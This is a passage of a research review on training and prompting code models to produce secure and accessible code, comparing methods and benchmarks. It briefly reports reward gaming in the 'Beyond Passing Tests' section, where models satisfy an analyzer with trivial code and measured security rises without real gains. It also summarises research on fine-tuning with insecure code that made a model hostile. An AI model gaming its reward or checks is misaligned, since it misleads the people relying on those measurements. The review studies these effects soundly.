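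For example, the instruction might be to generate an RSA key. The secure answer asks for 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one for 1,024, and everything else is identical. SafeCoder marks the tokens that differ (*m_t* = 1 for those and 0 elsewhere) and trains only on them, with one loss for the secure answer and another for the vulnerable one:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\bigl(1 - p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

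Suppose the model gives "1024", treated as one token, a probability of 0.7. The second loss is then −log 0.3, or 1.20. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. Without the marks, most of the training signal would come from code that is the same in both versions, since even in typical pairs only about 9% of the tokens differ.

SafeCoder randomly mixes security pairs with 5 or 12 times as much ordinary instruction data so that the model keeps its other skills. In tests of six models on 60 scenarios, this training produced secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than without it. However, SafeCoder used CodeQL both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the answers, and a later independent audit of SVEN and SafeCoder found that much of their "secure" code didn't work.

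### Training on preferences and on written rules

SafeCoder can only learn from vulnerabilities that programmers have fixed in public. ProSec, a method from 2024, produces its own examples. It uses a language model to invent programming tasks likely to bring out weaknesses listed in entries in the CWE catalogue. The model being trained attempts the tasks, and ProSec collects its vulnerable answers along with repaired versions. These tasks led to 25 times as much vulnerable code as those in an ordinary instruction dataset.

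ProSec then uses preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. A common form is direct preference optimization. For a request *x*, a repaired answer *y⁺* and a vulnerable answer *y⁻*, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the repaired answer more than the original model did. ProSec reports models 25% to 35% more secure than those trained by earlier methods, with no loss of usefulness.

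PurpCode (2025) comes closest to training on a written standard. The methods above leave the model to infer a rule from examples, while PurpCode first teaches it to recall explicit security rules and reason about them before it writes. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are both safe and useful. PurpCode also trains models to refuse to help attackers, so its overall safety scores don't measure secure coding alone.

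### Two methods from 2026 and their tests of older ones

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and makes its prediction from the last one. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on each layer of Seed-Coder-8B to tell vulnerable code from secure code. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-upper layers and faded towards the end, where the model prepares to predict the next token. The researchers argue that training methods that use only the last layer therefore miss some of the information about vulnerabilities in earlier layers.

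DeepGuard combines several upper layers and feeds them to a small "security analyzer", which gives each piece of code an average score *s* between 0 and 1. Its security loss is

$$L_{\text{security}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \Delta - (s_{\text{secure}} - s_{\text{vulnerable}})\bigr)$$

This term is zero once the secure version scores higher than the vulnerable one by a margin Δ. The total loss also includes the usual prediction loss on secure code and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the trained model writes code, DeepGuard slightly raises the probability of tokens that were common in secure examples and lowers it for tokens that were common in vulnerable ones. It makes larger adjustments when the analyzer gives the prompt a low score.

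The headline result is an average improvement of 11.9% in code that is both secure and correct, over five models. That figure is relative to SVEN. The joint scores for four of the models show what it means in practice:

| Model | No security training | SVEN | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
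| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 70.3% |

DeepGuard added 11 or 12 points for three models and less than 2 for the fourth. SVEN made almost no difference, although it showed large gains in its original tests. Those tests differed in both model and measurement. He and Vechev used CodeGen, and they tested security and functional correctness on separate sets of problems, so a program could count as secure without working. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, DeepGuard was beaten by CodeGuard+, which reached 76.5% without any training by intervening while the model writes.

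SecCoderX, the method Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, uses reinforcement learning throughout. Ordinary scanners were too slow to check thousands of programs at every step, and many can't handle code that doesn't compile, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and used its predictions as the reward. They also wrote 24,000 coding requests that tend to lead to vulnerable code, covering 24 weaknesses and five languages.

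A reward for security alone would encourage empty programs. SecCoderX therefore compares each answer with what the model wrote before security training:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{security}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{security}}\, r_{\text{length}}\,(1 + r_{\text{structure}})$$

The format reward is 1 for a properly marked code block. The security reward is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length reward is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and it drops to −2 for extreme changes. Structural similarity ranges from 0 to 1. A secure program within that length range and with a similarity of 0.8 gets an overall reward of 7.6. A vulnerable program of the same length gets 2, and an empty program in a properly marked code block gets −3.

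The formula doesn't test whether the program works, because writing tests for 24,000 requests would have cost too much. Instead, it uses the program's resemblance to the old answer as a proxy. On four benchmarks, the detector caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of its warnings were right, about the same as GPT-4.1.

The researchers trained three models and compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec on CyberSecEval and CWEval. In the score below, a secure program gets credit for the share of the task it completes, and a vulnerable program gets zero.

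| Model | No security training | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX is the only one of the three that helped, and its gain of "approximately 10%" comes to between 2 and 3.5 points. Models trained with ProSec or SafeCoder did worse than models with no security training. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SafeCoder, because He and colleagues designed it for models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, and Wu, Du and colleagues applied it to models that had. Researchers who test rival methods also have an interest in the outcome. Still, in the DeepGuard comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B also did worse with SafeCoder than without security training. Later tests have not supported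 the early claims that security training doesn't make models less useful.

### Training coding agents

All of these methods train models to write short programs. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work on whole projects. They first compared two agents on SusVibes, the benchmark of features from real Python projects. Even when both produced working code, the weaker agent, running Qwen 3.5 35B, was less than half as likely as the one running GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the hidden security risk. The weaker agent tended to stop once the feature worked.

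The training therefore begins with examples of four tasks: writing ordinary code, writing code when given a hint about the vulnerability, listing the security requirements that a description leaves out, and writing tests that distinguish a secure version from a vulnerable one. Including the last two kinds of example worked better than using a similar number of coding examples alone.

Two forms of further training follow, as alternatives. In the first, reinforcement learning, the agent earns 1 for code that passes the functional and security tests, 0.5 for code that works but is vulnerable, and between −1 and −0.5 for code that fails both or can't be run. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

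$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If all eight attempts work but are vulnerable, every reward is 0.5, so there is nothing to compare and the researchers drop the group. A model therefore can't learn a rule this way if it never follows the rule by chance. This could be a serious problem for log injection, since almost every working program in the CWEval study had that flaw.

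The alternative avoids this problem by using hints. The model attempts a task with only the ordinary request. A second copy, the "teacher", sees the same attempt along with a security hint, such as the type of weakness and how an attacker would exploit it. For each token, training brings the first copy's predictions closer to the teacher's:

$$\sum_t D\bigl(p_{\text{with hint}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\ p_{\text{without hint}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

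*D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and *y* is the attempt. In effect, the model learns to write as though somebody had told it about the risk. It can learn from every attempt, including failures.

As one would expect, reinforcement learning worked better than the hints where more attempts earned the full reward during training. On AutoBaxBench, where agents build web back ends from scratch, about 30% of attempts earned it, and reinforcement learning raised the joint score on held-out tasks from 18.5% to 33.9%. On features for existing projects, the setting closest to everyday work, only 15% of attempts earned the full reward. The hints did better there, but they raised the joint score on held-out tasks only from 13.3% to 15.3%.

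The training examples came from two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating their better code, which would also explain why the agent wrote more working code. The developer of a leading model doesn't have a stronger model to imitate.

### Accessibility has far less evidence

For accessibility, the main experiment is A11yn, by Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 6,800 requests for web pages. The model wrote six versions of each page, a browser rendered them, and axe-core looked for violations. The reward for a page was

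$$r = \max\Bigl(0,\ 2 - \sum_v w_v N_v\Bigr)$$

*N_v* is the number of elements with violations of severity *v*, and the weights *w_v* are 0.1 for minor violations, 0.2 for moderate, 0.3 for serious and 0.4 for critical. A page with three contrast failures, which axe-core rates as serious, gets a reward of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and a page with seven or more gets 0. Training then used the formula for *A* above to compare the six rewards, so it needed no examples of accessible pages.

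Training cut a small model's inaccessibility rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on 300 test requests based on real web pages. The rate is a severity-weighted count of violations divided by the number of elements on the page. The trained model did better than two much larger models without the training, GPT-4.1 (0.27) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.29), and better than the same small model with three rounds of checker feedback (0.21). GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance 3.6 out of 5 both before and after training.

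The violations that fell most were not the ones that matter most for WCAG:

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Content outside a labelled region of the page | 894 | 143 |
| Low-contrast text | 702 | 418 |
| No single main region | 164 | 17 |
| Links without text | 129 | 47 |

Labelled regions help screen-reader users jump around a page, but axe-core classes the first and third rules in this table as best practices, not WCAG requirements. These two rules account for about half of the improvement in the weighted count. Contrast failures fell by only 40%, and the trained model's pages still averaged 1.4 each, while WCAG allows none.

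This is a disappointing result for the rule that should be the easiest to train. One possible reason is that A11yn's model is trained on a single number for the whole page, without the contrast ratios or any indication of which of many choices lowered that number. A reward for each colour pair might teach the rule faster.

The pages were also small. The published rates imply about 45 elements each, compared with 1,437 on the average home page in WebAIM's latest scan. Axe-core supplied both the reward and the test score, so the results don't show whether faults it doesn't detect became less common. The reward doesn't measure content, so a nearly blank page with a title, a declared language and a main region could earn close to the maximum, though a separate penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this.

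In *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair web pages that violate accessibility standards. They had an annotator correct 1,500 pages by hand, at 7 to 10 minutes each, and used 500 of them for training. The model receives a page's code, a screenshot and a checker's report, and learns to predict the corrected code with the ordinary next-token loss. On the other 1,000 pages, violations fell from 5.34 per page to 0.21, whereas GPT-5, given detailed instructions on WCAG, left 1.68. The trained model also preserved the design much better. But it needs a faulty page and a report as input, so the experiment doesn't show that its default output improved. In principle, the corrected pairs could also be used to train that default output, much as SafeCoder's pairs are for security.

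*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) is closer to A11yn. It describes a generator of interactive data displays whose reward is a quality score multiplied by an accessibility factor. Multiplying the two makes it harder for an attractive design to compensate for missing form labels. The accessibility check analyzes the source code. It was produced by an automated process that looks for faults an earlier reward missed and revises the reward to catch them.

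A better reward would also cover what axe-core can't judge, such as whether an image's description is useful. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) planted semantic faults in web pages and found that language model judges caught 80% to 92% of them. They suggest using such judges as rewards. This would extend training to more of WCAG, but the judgments would be less certain than checks a script can run.

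The accessibility evidence is much weaker than the security evidence. Other teams have tested several of the security methods on shared benchmarks that run the code, while A11yn's main result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one checker.

### Whether the training carries over to other weaknesses

CWE lists hundreds of weaknesses, and no training set covers them all. If a model learns only to replace 1,024-bit keys with 2,048-bit keys, it has to be trained again for each of the other weaknesses.

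The best evidence of transfer comes from SecureVibe. Wang and colleagues picked out test tasks for weaknesses whose CWE numbers were absent from the training data, 78 tasks in SusVibes and 140 in BaxBench, another set of web back ends. The BaxBench tasks covered three of these weaknesses, including log injection.

| | Before | After | Training that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, working code | 20.5% | 38.5% | Hints |
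| SusVibes, working and secure | 7.7% | 19.2% | Hints |
| BaxBench, working and secure | 10.7% | 17.9% | Reinforcement learning |

The gain on SusVibes, from 6 tasks to 15, is unlikely to be chance. Much of it comes from the model writing more code that works, while the secure share of working solutions rose from 37.5% to 50%. A new CWE number also doesn't always mean an unfamiliar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that unsafe file upload, another of the weaknesses absent from the training, resembles path traversal, which the training covered. The results are good evidence that security habits extend to related weaknesses, and weaker evidence that they extend to unrelated ones.

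SafeCoder did much worse outside its own tests. In the SecCoderX comparison, it raised all three models' share of secure answers on CyberSecEval but lowered it on CWEval. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share on CWEval fell from 33.6% to 19.5%.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced weaknesses more, and more consistently, than prompting. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuning reduced them by 80.8%, compared with 58.8% for one of the prompting methods. In rare cases, however, the fine-tuned models introduced new weaknesses, such as accepting input without checking it or failing to limit the number of requests.

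A11yn's tests can't show whether a model trained with axe-core also learns to connect a checkbox to its helper text, which axe-core doesn't check.

### General ability and cost

Some training makes a model's code more secure but leaves the model able to solve fewer problems, which is not worthwhile. In the SecCoderX comparison, SafeCoder cut Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score on HumanEval+, a more thoroughly tested version of HumanEval, from 75.0% to 54.3%. SecCoderX raised it to 77.7%. SecureVibe's models also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks not specific to security, from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%. The loss is therefore avoidable, at least for models of this size.

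Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, raises the more awkward possibility that the same computing effort would do as much good without any training. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, then re-tested ten techniques on four models against a simple method. In that method, the model writes several programs and the one that ranks best is kept, with a code analyzer's verdict counting heavily in the ranking. At equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 calls to the model, training beat this method only on the number of issues the analyzer counted. In a larger comparison of 66 techniques of all kinds on Gemma 4 31B, only one clearly beat the simple method, and that result could be due to chance.

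Defenders of training have in mind the person who asks once and accepts the answer, and few would recommend it to a team that already generates sixteen programs and ranks them. Many techniques did beat a single attempt, but the finding weakens any claim that training gives models an ability they otherwise lack. It also casts doubt on results that rely on one analyzer, whose rules a model can satisfy with trivial code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* found that measured security could improve during reinforcement learning without a matching improvement on held-out tests. Rewards based on attacks that can be rerun automatically gave better held-out results.

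The published experiments were cheap by industry standards. A11yn needed eight A6000 GPUs and SecureVibe eight B200s. WebAccessVL's 500 training pages took roughly 60 to 80 hours of skilled work, at 7 to 10 minutes a page. Training also saves money later. Repeated checker feedback added an average of 4,584 tokens per request in Yoon and colleagues' test, while A11yn's model needed none.

A standard trained into the model takes more work to keep up to date than one written in a prompt. WCAG and the OWASP list both change from time to time, and while a team can edit a prompt the same afternoon, a trained model keeps following the old version until someone retrains it. Each new base model also needs the training.

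### When training on insecure code changes other behaviour

Some of these methods include insecure code in training, which one line of research suggests requires care. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained vulnerabilities and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The same training answers did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter too. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and other researchers have since produced the effect in other models and with other harmful data, such as bad medical advice. OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed it. SafeCoder and ProSec train models to avoid vulnerable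 code rather than imitate it, and SVEN confines imitation to an optional prefix. Betley's experiment also used only insecure answers, so it doesn't show that the scattered mistakes in an ordinary corpus do similar harm.

### What large developers have disclosed

SecureVibe is the most detailed account here from a large company. Microsoft Research did most of the work and has released the code and data, but it is a research project on another company's open-weight model and doesn't describe how Microsoft trains its own products. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models includes tests for insecure code. It also describes Code Shield, a filter that scans a model's output for insecure code but doesn't train the model.

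Benchmark scores are only weak evidence of whether the leading commercial models were trained to avoid specific security weaknesses. OpenAI's flagship models eliminated cross-site scripting on CWEval but made no progress on log injection. Training that targeted cross-site scripting but not log injection would produce that pattern, and so might a corpus with better examples of how to prevent the first than the second.

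Accessibility scores are just as ambiguous. In Microsoft's test, OpenAI's models had almost no axe-core failures, but they did no better than Claude Opus 4.7 on the hand-written tests. We would expect this if OpenAI had used axe-core or something like it as a reward. However, GPT-5.6 Sol came last in the study of whole websites, which used axe-core as one of its three checkers, and this is evidence against that explanation. Only a developer's own account of its training could resolve the ambiguity.

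## The case for stating the standard in the prompt

Stating the standard in a request doesn't require the data, hardware or access to the model's weights that retraining does, and it may be enough, because the model's training data almost certainly includes the standard. WCAG and the CWE catalogue are public, and many web pages quote and explain them. The repair experiments described earlier also showed that models can often correct code they first got wrong. People who favour prompting conclude that the model has learned the rule but doesn't apply it when given an ordinary request.

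Going by the training formula, a reminder in the prompt should help. A phrase like "must meet WCAG 2.2 at Level AA" tends to appear near code by people who care about accessibility, so including it should make the model more likely to write that sort of code, much as the "good" label did in Korbak's experiment with Python style. Most models have also been further trained to follow instructions, which should make a reminder more effective.

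Prompting has practical advantages too. It works on proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't change. A short reminder adds a few dozen tokens, compared with the 4,584 per request that repeated checker feedback added in the A11yn experiment. When European law moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2, a company can immediately change the version number in its prompt. A prompt can also include facts that no public corpus contains, such as which colours a brand allows or which function a project uses to clean text before logging it.

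### Ways to put a standard in a prompt

Suppose a developer wants a login routine without the log injection flaw. The easiest option is to add a general reminder to the prompt, such as "write secure code". This requires no knowledge of security, but the model then has to work out which of hundreds of weaknesses matter for this routine.

The developer could instead write "avoid CWE-117" or, for a web page, "meet success criterion 1.4.3". This is more precise, but only someone who has already spotted the risk would write it.

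Software can also look up the relevant passage of the standard and paste it into the prompt, as SecGent does with text from the CWE catalogue, so the model doesn't have to recall the exact rule. Or a team can keep instructions, general or specific, in a file that a coding agent reads before every task. The person making the request doesn't have to know the instructions exist.

### General reminders and named weaknesses

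Mark Vero and colleagues compared reminders directly in *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model writes the server-side code of a web application. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. Tests check that the application works, and scripted attacks then check whether it can be exploited.

Each model got the tasks in three versions: one that didn't mention security, one with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and one with a reminder that named the weaknesses the attacks would target. The last version uses the benchmark's answer key, so its results show the most a reminder could achieve rather than what a developer would normally get.

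The more specific reminders made working programs more secure, but fewer programs worked. *BaxBench*'s summary of its results attributes this to the extra complexity that security requirements add to the coding. A joint score shows whether the trade is worthwhile. If *p* is the share of programs that work and *s* is the share of those that are secure, the joint score is

$$J = p \times s$$

If a reminder raises *s* from 50% to 60% but lowers *p* from 60% to 50%, the joint score stays at 30% and the developer gains nothing.

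In the published results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 62%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. According to the benchmark's summary, the best model's joint score, the share of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, was 38%. These results predate the strongest models of 2026.

Specific wording also mattered in other experiments. In the calibration study by Siddiq and colleagues, two of the three models replaced unsafe functions only after a prompt named some of those functions and allowed replacements. But when Zhao and colleagues added hints about the vulnerability to their SusVibes tasks, the hints did not solve the agents' security problems.

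### When security guidance costs working code

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 105 functions from 30 real Java projects. CodeQL had flagged a vulnerability in each function, and security engineers had confirmed it. The model must write each function again from a description that gives no hint of the vulnerability. Log injection accounts for 56.2% of the tasks.

The projects' own tests check whether the new function works. CodeQL then scans it, and several language models review any warning. The researchers checked a sample of 89 CodeQL warnings by hand and found that only 44.9% were right. With the models' review, the figure rose to 81.7%.

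The benchmark is so hard that none of the five models reached a joint score of 6% on a single attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code most often, but on only 16.2% of the tasks. The other models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

The researchers then added five security principles to the prompt, based on OWASP's guidance and the kinds of weakness in the benchmark. The joint scores of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 improved, and they wrote as much working code as before. Claude's share of working code fell from 16.2% to 9.5%, so the secure share of its working functions would have to rise 1.7-fold to keep its joint score level.

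The numbers are small enough that chance could account for some of the differences between models. Claude went from 17 working functions to 10, and a joint score of 6% is about six functions. But the loss has a plausible cause, since Wang and colleagues report that the guidelines often led to code that didn't compile. A model that tries to clean a value before logging it may call a helper function that the project doesn't have, and one such call stops a Java program from compiling.

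The same study tested retrieving the project's code, rather than the text of a standard. Relevant functions from elsewhere in the project helped the models write working code but made little difference to security. One retriever used CodeQL to find the functions that the dangerous data passes through. It often did worse than an ordinary text search because it left out the utility functions and class definitions that the new code needed.

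### Six levels of guidance

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security consultancy IOActive, varied the wording of the reminder more finely. It tested nine models at six levels of guidance, from no mention of security to an instruction to review and fix their own output. Automated static detectors gave each program 2 points if secure, 1 if partly secure and 0 if vulnerable. The table shows the percentage of available points for four of the models and the average for all nine.

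| Guidance in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o Mini | CodeLlama 34B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| "Write secure code" | 61.7 | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| Brief mention of the threat | 59.9 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Detailed principles | 60.5 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| Examples of secure and insecure code | 61.8 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
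| Review and fix your own output | 61.4 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.0 |

The instruction "write secure code" produced the lowest score of the six levels for five of the nine models, although Flood expected each level to improve on the one before. The two Claude models gained about 3 to 7 points from every kind of guidance, while CodeLlama lost 4 to 7 points whatever the prompt added. Code examples worked best on average, but scored only 1.5 points higher than no guidance.

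I would not read much into the smaller differences, and neither should a team choosing a prompt.

When Flood ran models five times on the same requests at a temperature of 1, the best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average. The Claude gains are more believable than most because they appear at every level.

A bigger problem is that Flood didn't test whether the programs worked, so a short or incomplete program with little to flag could score well. In IOActive's main test, which gave no guidance, StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same detectors. If a reminder led a weaker model to write more code, its score could fall for that reason alone.

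The report's advice also goes further than its results. Flood recommends no security prompting for models that run locally, but one of those, Qwen 3 Coder, gained 3 points from the code examples. The warning that self-review "degrades" OpenAI's models by 83% means they lost 83% of their gain from code examples, though they still scored slightly higher than with no guidance.

### Asking for an accessible page

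The results for accessibility are just as mixed. In one experiment in the review by Aljedaani and Mollik, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku made home pages for banking apps, with and without a prompt about accessibility. Accessibility experts rated the severity of the problems from 0 to 4.

| Prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of accessibility | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Accessibility requested | 0.4 | 0.2 |
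| After the model reviewed its own page | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Asking cut the average severity by about 70% for both models, and a round of self-review removed the rest. But the test covered one kind of page and relied on two experts. In another experiment in the review, follow-up requests to AI design tools improved the design in only 42% of cases.

Suh and colleagues got the opposite result when they had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrite parts of ten real websites. Besides the neutral prompt, they tried three that mentioned accessibility. The first told the model to comply with WCAG and avoid any violations. The second added a description of each rule the models had broken (34 from AChecker and 16 from QualWeb), with a correct and an incorrect example. The third gave the WCAG instruction and then had the model review its own code once. The table gives the average inaccessibility rates, where lower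 is better.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, AChecker | Qwen, AChecker | GPT-4o, QualWeb | Qwen, QualWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Comply with WCAG | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
| WCAG with rules and examples | 0.449 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| WCAG, then self-review | 0.381 | 0.423 | 0.112 | 0.122 |

Asking for accessibility made the code worse in eleven of the twelve comparisons with the neutral prompt. The exception was Qwen on QualWeb with rules and examples, where the rate fell from 0.113 to 0.111.

 

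The result for the plain WCAG instruction is fragile because most of it comes from one site per model. On AChecker, GPT-4o's rate for the Flutter site rose from 0.170 to 0.630. Without Flutter, GPT-4o did slightly better with the instruction (0.359) than with the neutral prompt (0.366). Without the Bootstrap site, Qwen's two averages are almost equal. The prompt with rules and examples, which comes closest to pasting in the standard itself, did worse more consistently, on seven of the ten sites for GPT-4o and six for Qwen.

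The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Experts judged how serious the problems on a whole page were, while the checkers counted faulty elements, weighting them equally. Suh and colleagues also had the models write each page in separate blocks, without the rest of the page as context. In the WebAccessVL study, GPT-5 removed about two-thirds of the violations when given detailed WCAG instructions. It was repairing complete pages rather than writing new ones, but the result suggests that a stronger model given the whole page can use such instructions.

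Suh and colleagues also measured which parts of a prompt matter, using their repair method, FeedA11y. They removed one part of its prompt at a time and recorded how much the inaccessibility rate rose:

| Part removed | Increase in inaccessibility rate |
|---|---|
| Colours and other styles of the page's elements | 15.01% |
| Instruction to make the code accessible | 14.83% |
| Rules for testing each criterion | 9.02% |
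| Code examples | 2.23% |
| Descriptions of the guidelines | 0.99% |

The descriptions of the guidelines made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model had already learned them. The page's styles mattered most. A model choosing a caption's colour can't calculate the contrast ratio without the background colour, even if it has learned the formula.

### How a request for accessibility can add ARIA errors

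Models that get a general request for accessibility tend to add ARIA attributes, including in places that don't need them. Suh and colleagues found that some of these attributes conflicted with the rest of the page and created new violations. These three invented lines show how that can happen:

```html
<button aria-label="Submit the form">Send</button>
<input type="email" aria-describedby="email-help">
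<div role="navigation">...</div>
```

The button was fine without ARIA, because a screen reader would have read out "Send". The added label replaces that name, so a person who controls the computer by voice and says "Send" may not be able to press it. The second line refers to a help text called `email-help`, and the reference is broken if the page has no such element. The attribute in the third line turns a plain box into a navigation region. If the page has other navigation regions, each needs its own label.

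All three additions look like careful work, and a developer who knows little about accessibility might take them as evidence that the model followed its instructions.

Aljedaani and Mollik list incorrect or broken ARIA among the faults that language models introduce or make worse, citing four studies. Suh and colleagues' block-by-block method probably exaggerated the problem, and their paper doesn't say how much of the overall increase in violations came from ARIA. A more specific instruction might avoid some of these errors, for example by telling the model to add ARIA only where ordinary HTML has no equivalent.

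### Users who do not know to ask

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the reminder to the prompt. In practice, someone has to think of adding it, and the people who most need accessible or secure defaults are the least likely to do so.

In *CodeA11y*, a study presented at the CHI conference in 2025, Peya Mowar and colleagues watched 16 developers with no accessibility training build web interfaces with an AI coding assistant. The developers did not ask the assistant for accessible code. They also skipped steps that only a person could finish, such as replacing placeholder text in an image description, and they had no way to tell whether the result was accessible.

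Better prompting addresses only the first of these problems. A model can write an `alt` attribute for a photograph without knowing what the photograph shows or why it is on the page.

The researchers then built CodeA11y, an extension for GitHub Copilot that asks for accessible code on the developer's behalf. It also points out existing accessibility errors in the project and reminds the developer to complete the manual steps. In a controlled study with 20 other novice developers, it helped them follow accessibility practices. Because the extension combines instructions, error detection and reminders, the study can't show how much the instructions alone helped.

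### Supplying the instructions by default

The usual reply to this objection is that someone other than the user can ask for the standard, and CodeA11y is one example of this. A company that sells a coding tool can add instructions to every request, and a team can put them in its project files.

In a test in IOActive's report, OpenAI's Codex app, running GPT-5.4, scored 78.7% on 730 requests that didn't mention security. With a security skill, a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task matches the file's description, it scored 83.8% on the same requests, and the number of vulnerable programs fell from 125 to 90. Huq and colleagues tested similar files for accessibility.

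The software around the model made a larger difference than the skill did. GPT-5.4 scored only 59.5% when Flood used it without the app, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% inside Claude Code. Hidden instructions may explain part of this difference, but these products also let the model plan, edit files and run programs, and the test doesn't separate these effects.

Teams can also write down concrete requirements instead of general advice. Ong and Vikati (2026) ran 12 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex built applications to a specification, then attacked those applications. Of the 33 tests, 25 covered stated requirements, such as refusing a request without a valid token or rejecting an uploaded program file. According to Amplifying's *ai security decisions*, the write-up of the same experiment, Claude Code met 84.7% of these and Codex 83.3%. The framework mattered more than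 the agent, with scores of 92% to 96% for FastAPI and 73% to 75% for Next.js.

The agents met most of the specification's requirements but missed about one in six. A specification covers only what its author thought of. The other eight tests checked for protections that nobody had requested, such as rejecting a one-letter password or slowing down repeated login attempts.

A vendor doesn't know what the next user will build, so its default instructions have to be fairly general, and general reminders did worst in several of the security tests. This is less of a problem for accessibility, where the same six kinds of error make up nearly all the errors WAVE detects on popular home pages. A short default list could name those six for every web page. In security, the relevant weakness changes from task to task, though a few weaknesses, such as log injection, are common enough to name every time.

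Existing code in a project can also weaken the effect of standing instructions. Both Codex in 2021 and the recent agents that Sun and colleagues tested wrote worse code when the surrounding code was faulty, and telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little. A team that adds a file of security instructions to an old project may therefore benefit less than a team that adds one to a new project.

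## The case for checking code with tools and repairing it

A model can follow an instruction badly without anyone noticing. A checker can catch this because it examines the code the model wrote, and its results don't depend on which patterns were common in the training data. For example, axe-core computes a contrast ratio from the text and background colours, so it gets the same answer however often pale captions appear in that data.

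A checker's report is also easier to act on than a general rule. A model told to "comply with WCAG" has to work out which criteria a page breaks and where, and in the experiment by Suh and colleagues the models responded by adding ARIA attributes that created new faults. If a report lists one link, its two colours and their contrast ratio, the model only has to choose a lighter grey.

A model could instead review its own code, and the agents that Sun and colleagues tested recognised most of the flaws in their code when asked to look. But general reviews tend to catch broken code more than insecure code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested two agents on CWEval, one writing each program and the other approving or rejecting it. Across four open-weight models, an average of 79.1% of the programs worked but only 62.4% passed the security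 tests. When the models were given relevant text from the CWE catalogue and no review, 70.4% of their programs were secure.

### How the loop repairs a link and a log entry

*AccessGuru* is a system for repairing existing web pages. Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025), in *AccessGuru*, illustrate it with a link like this:

```html
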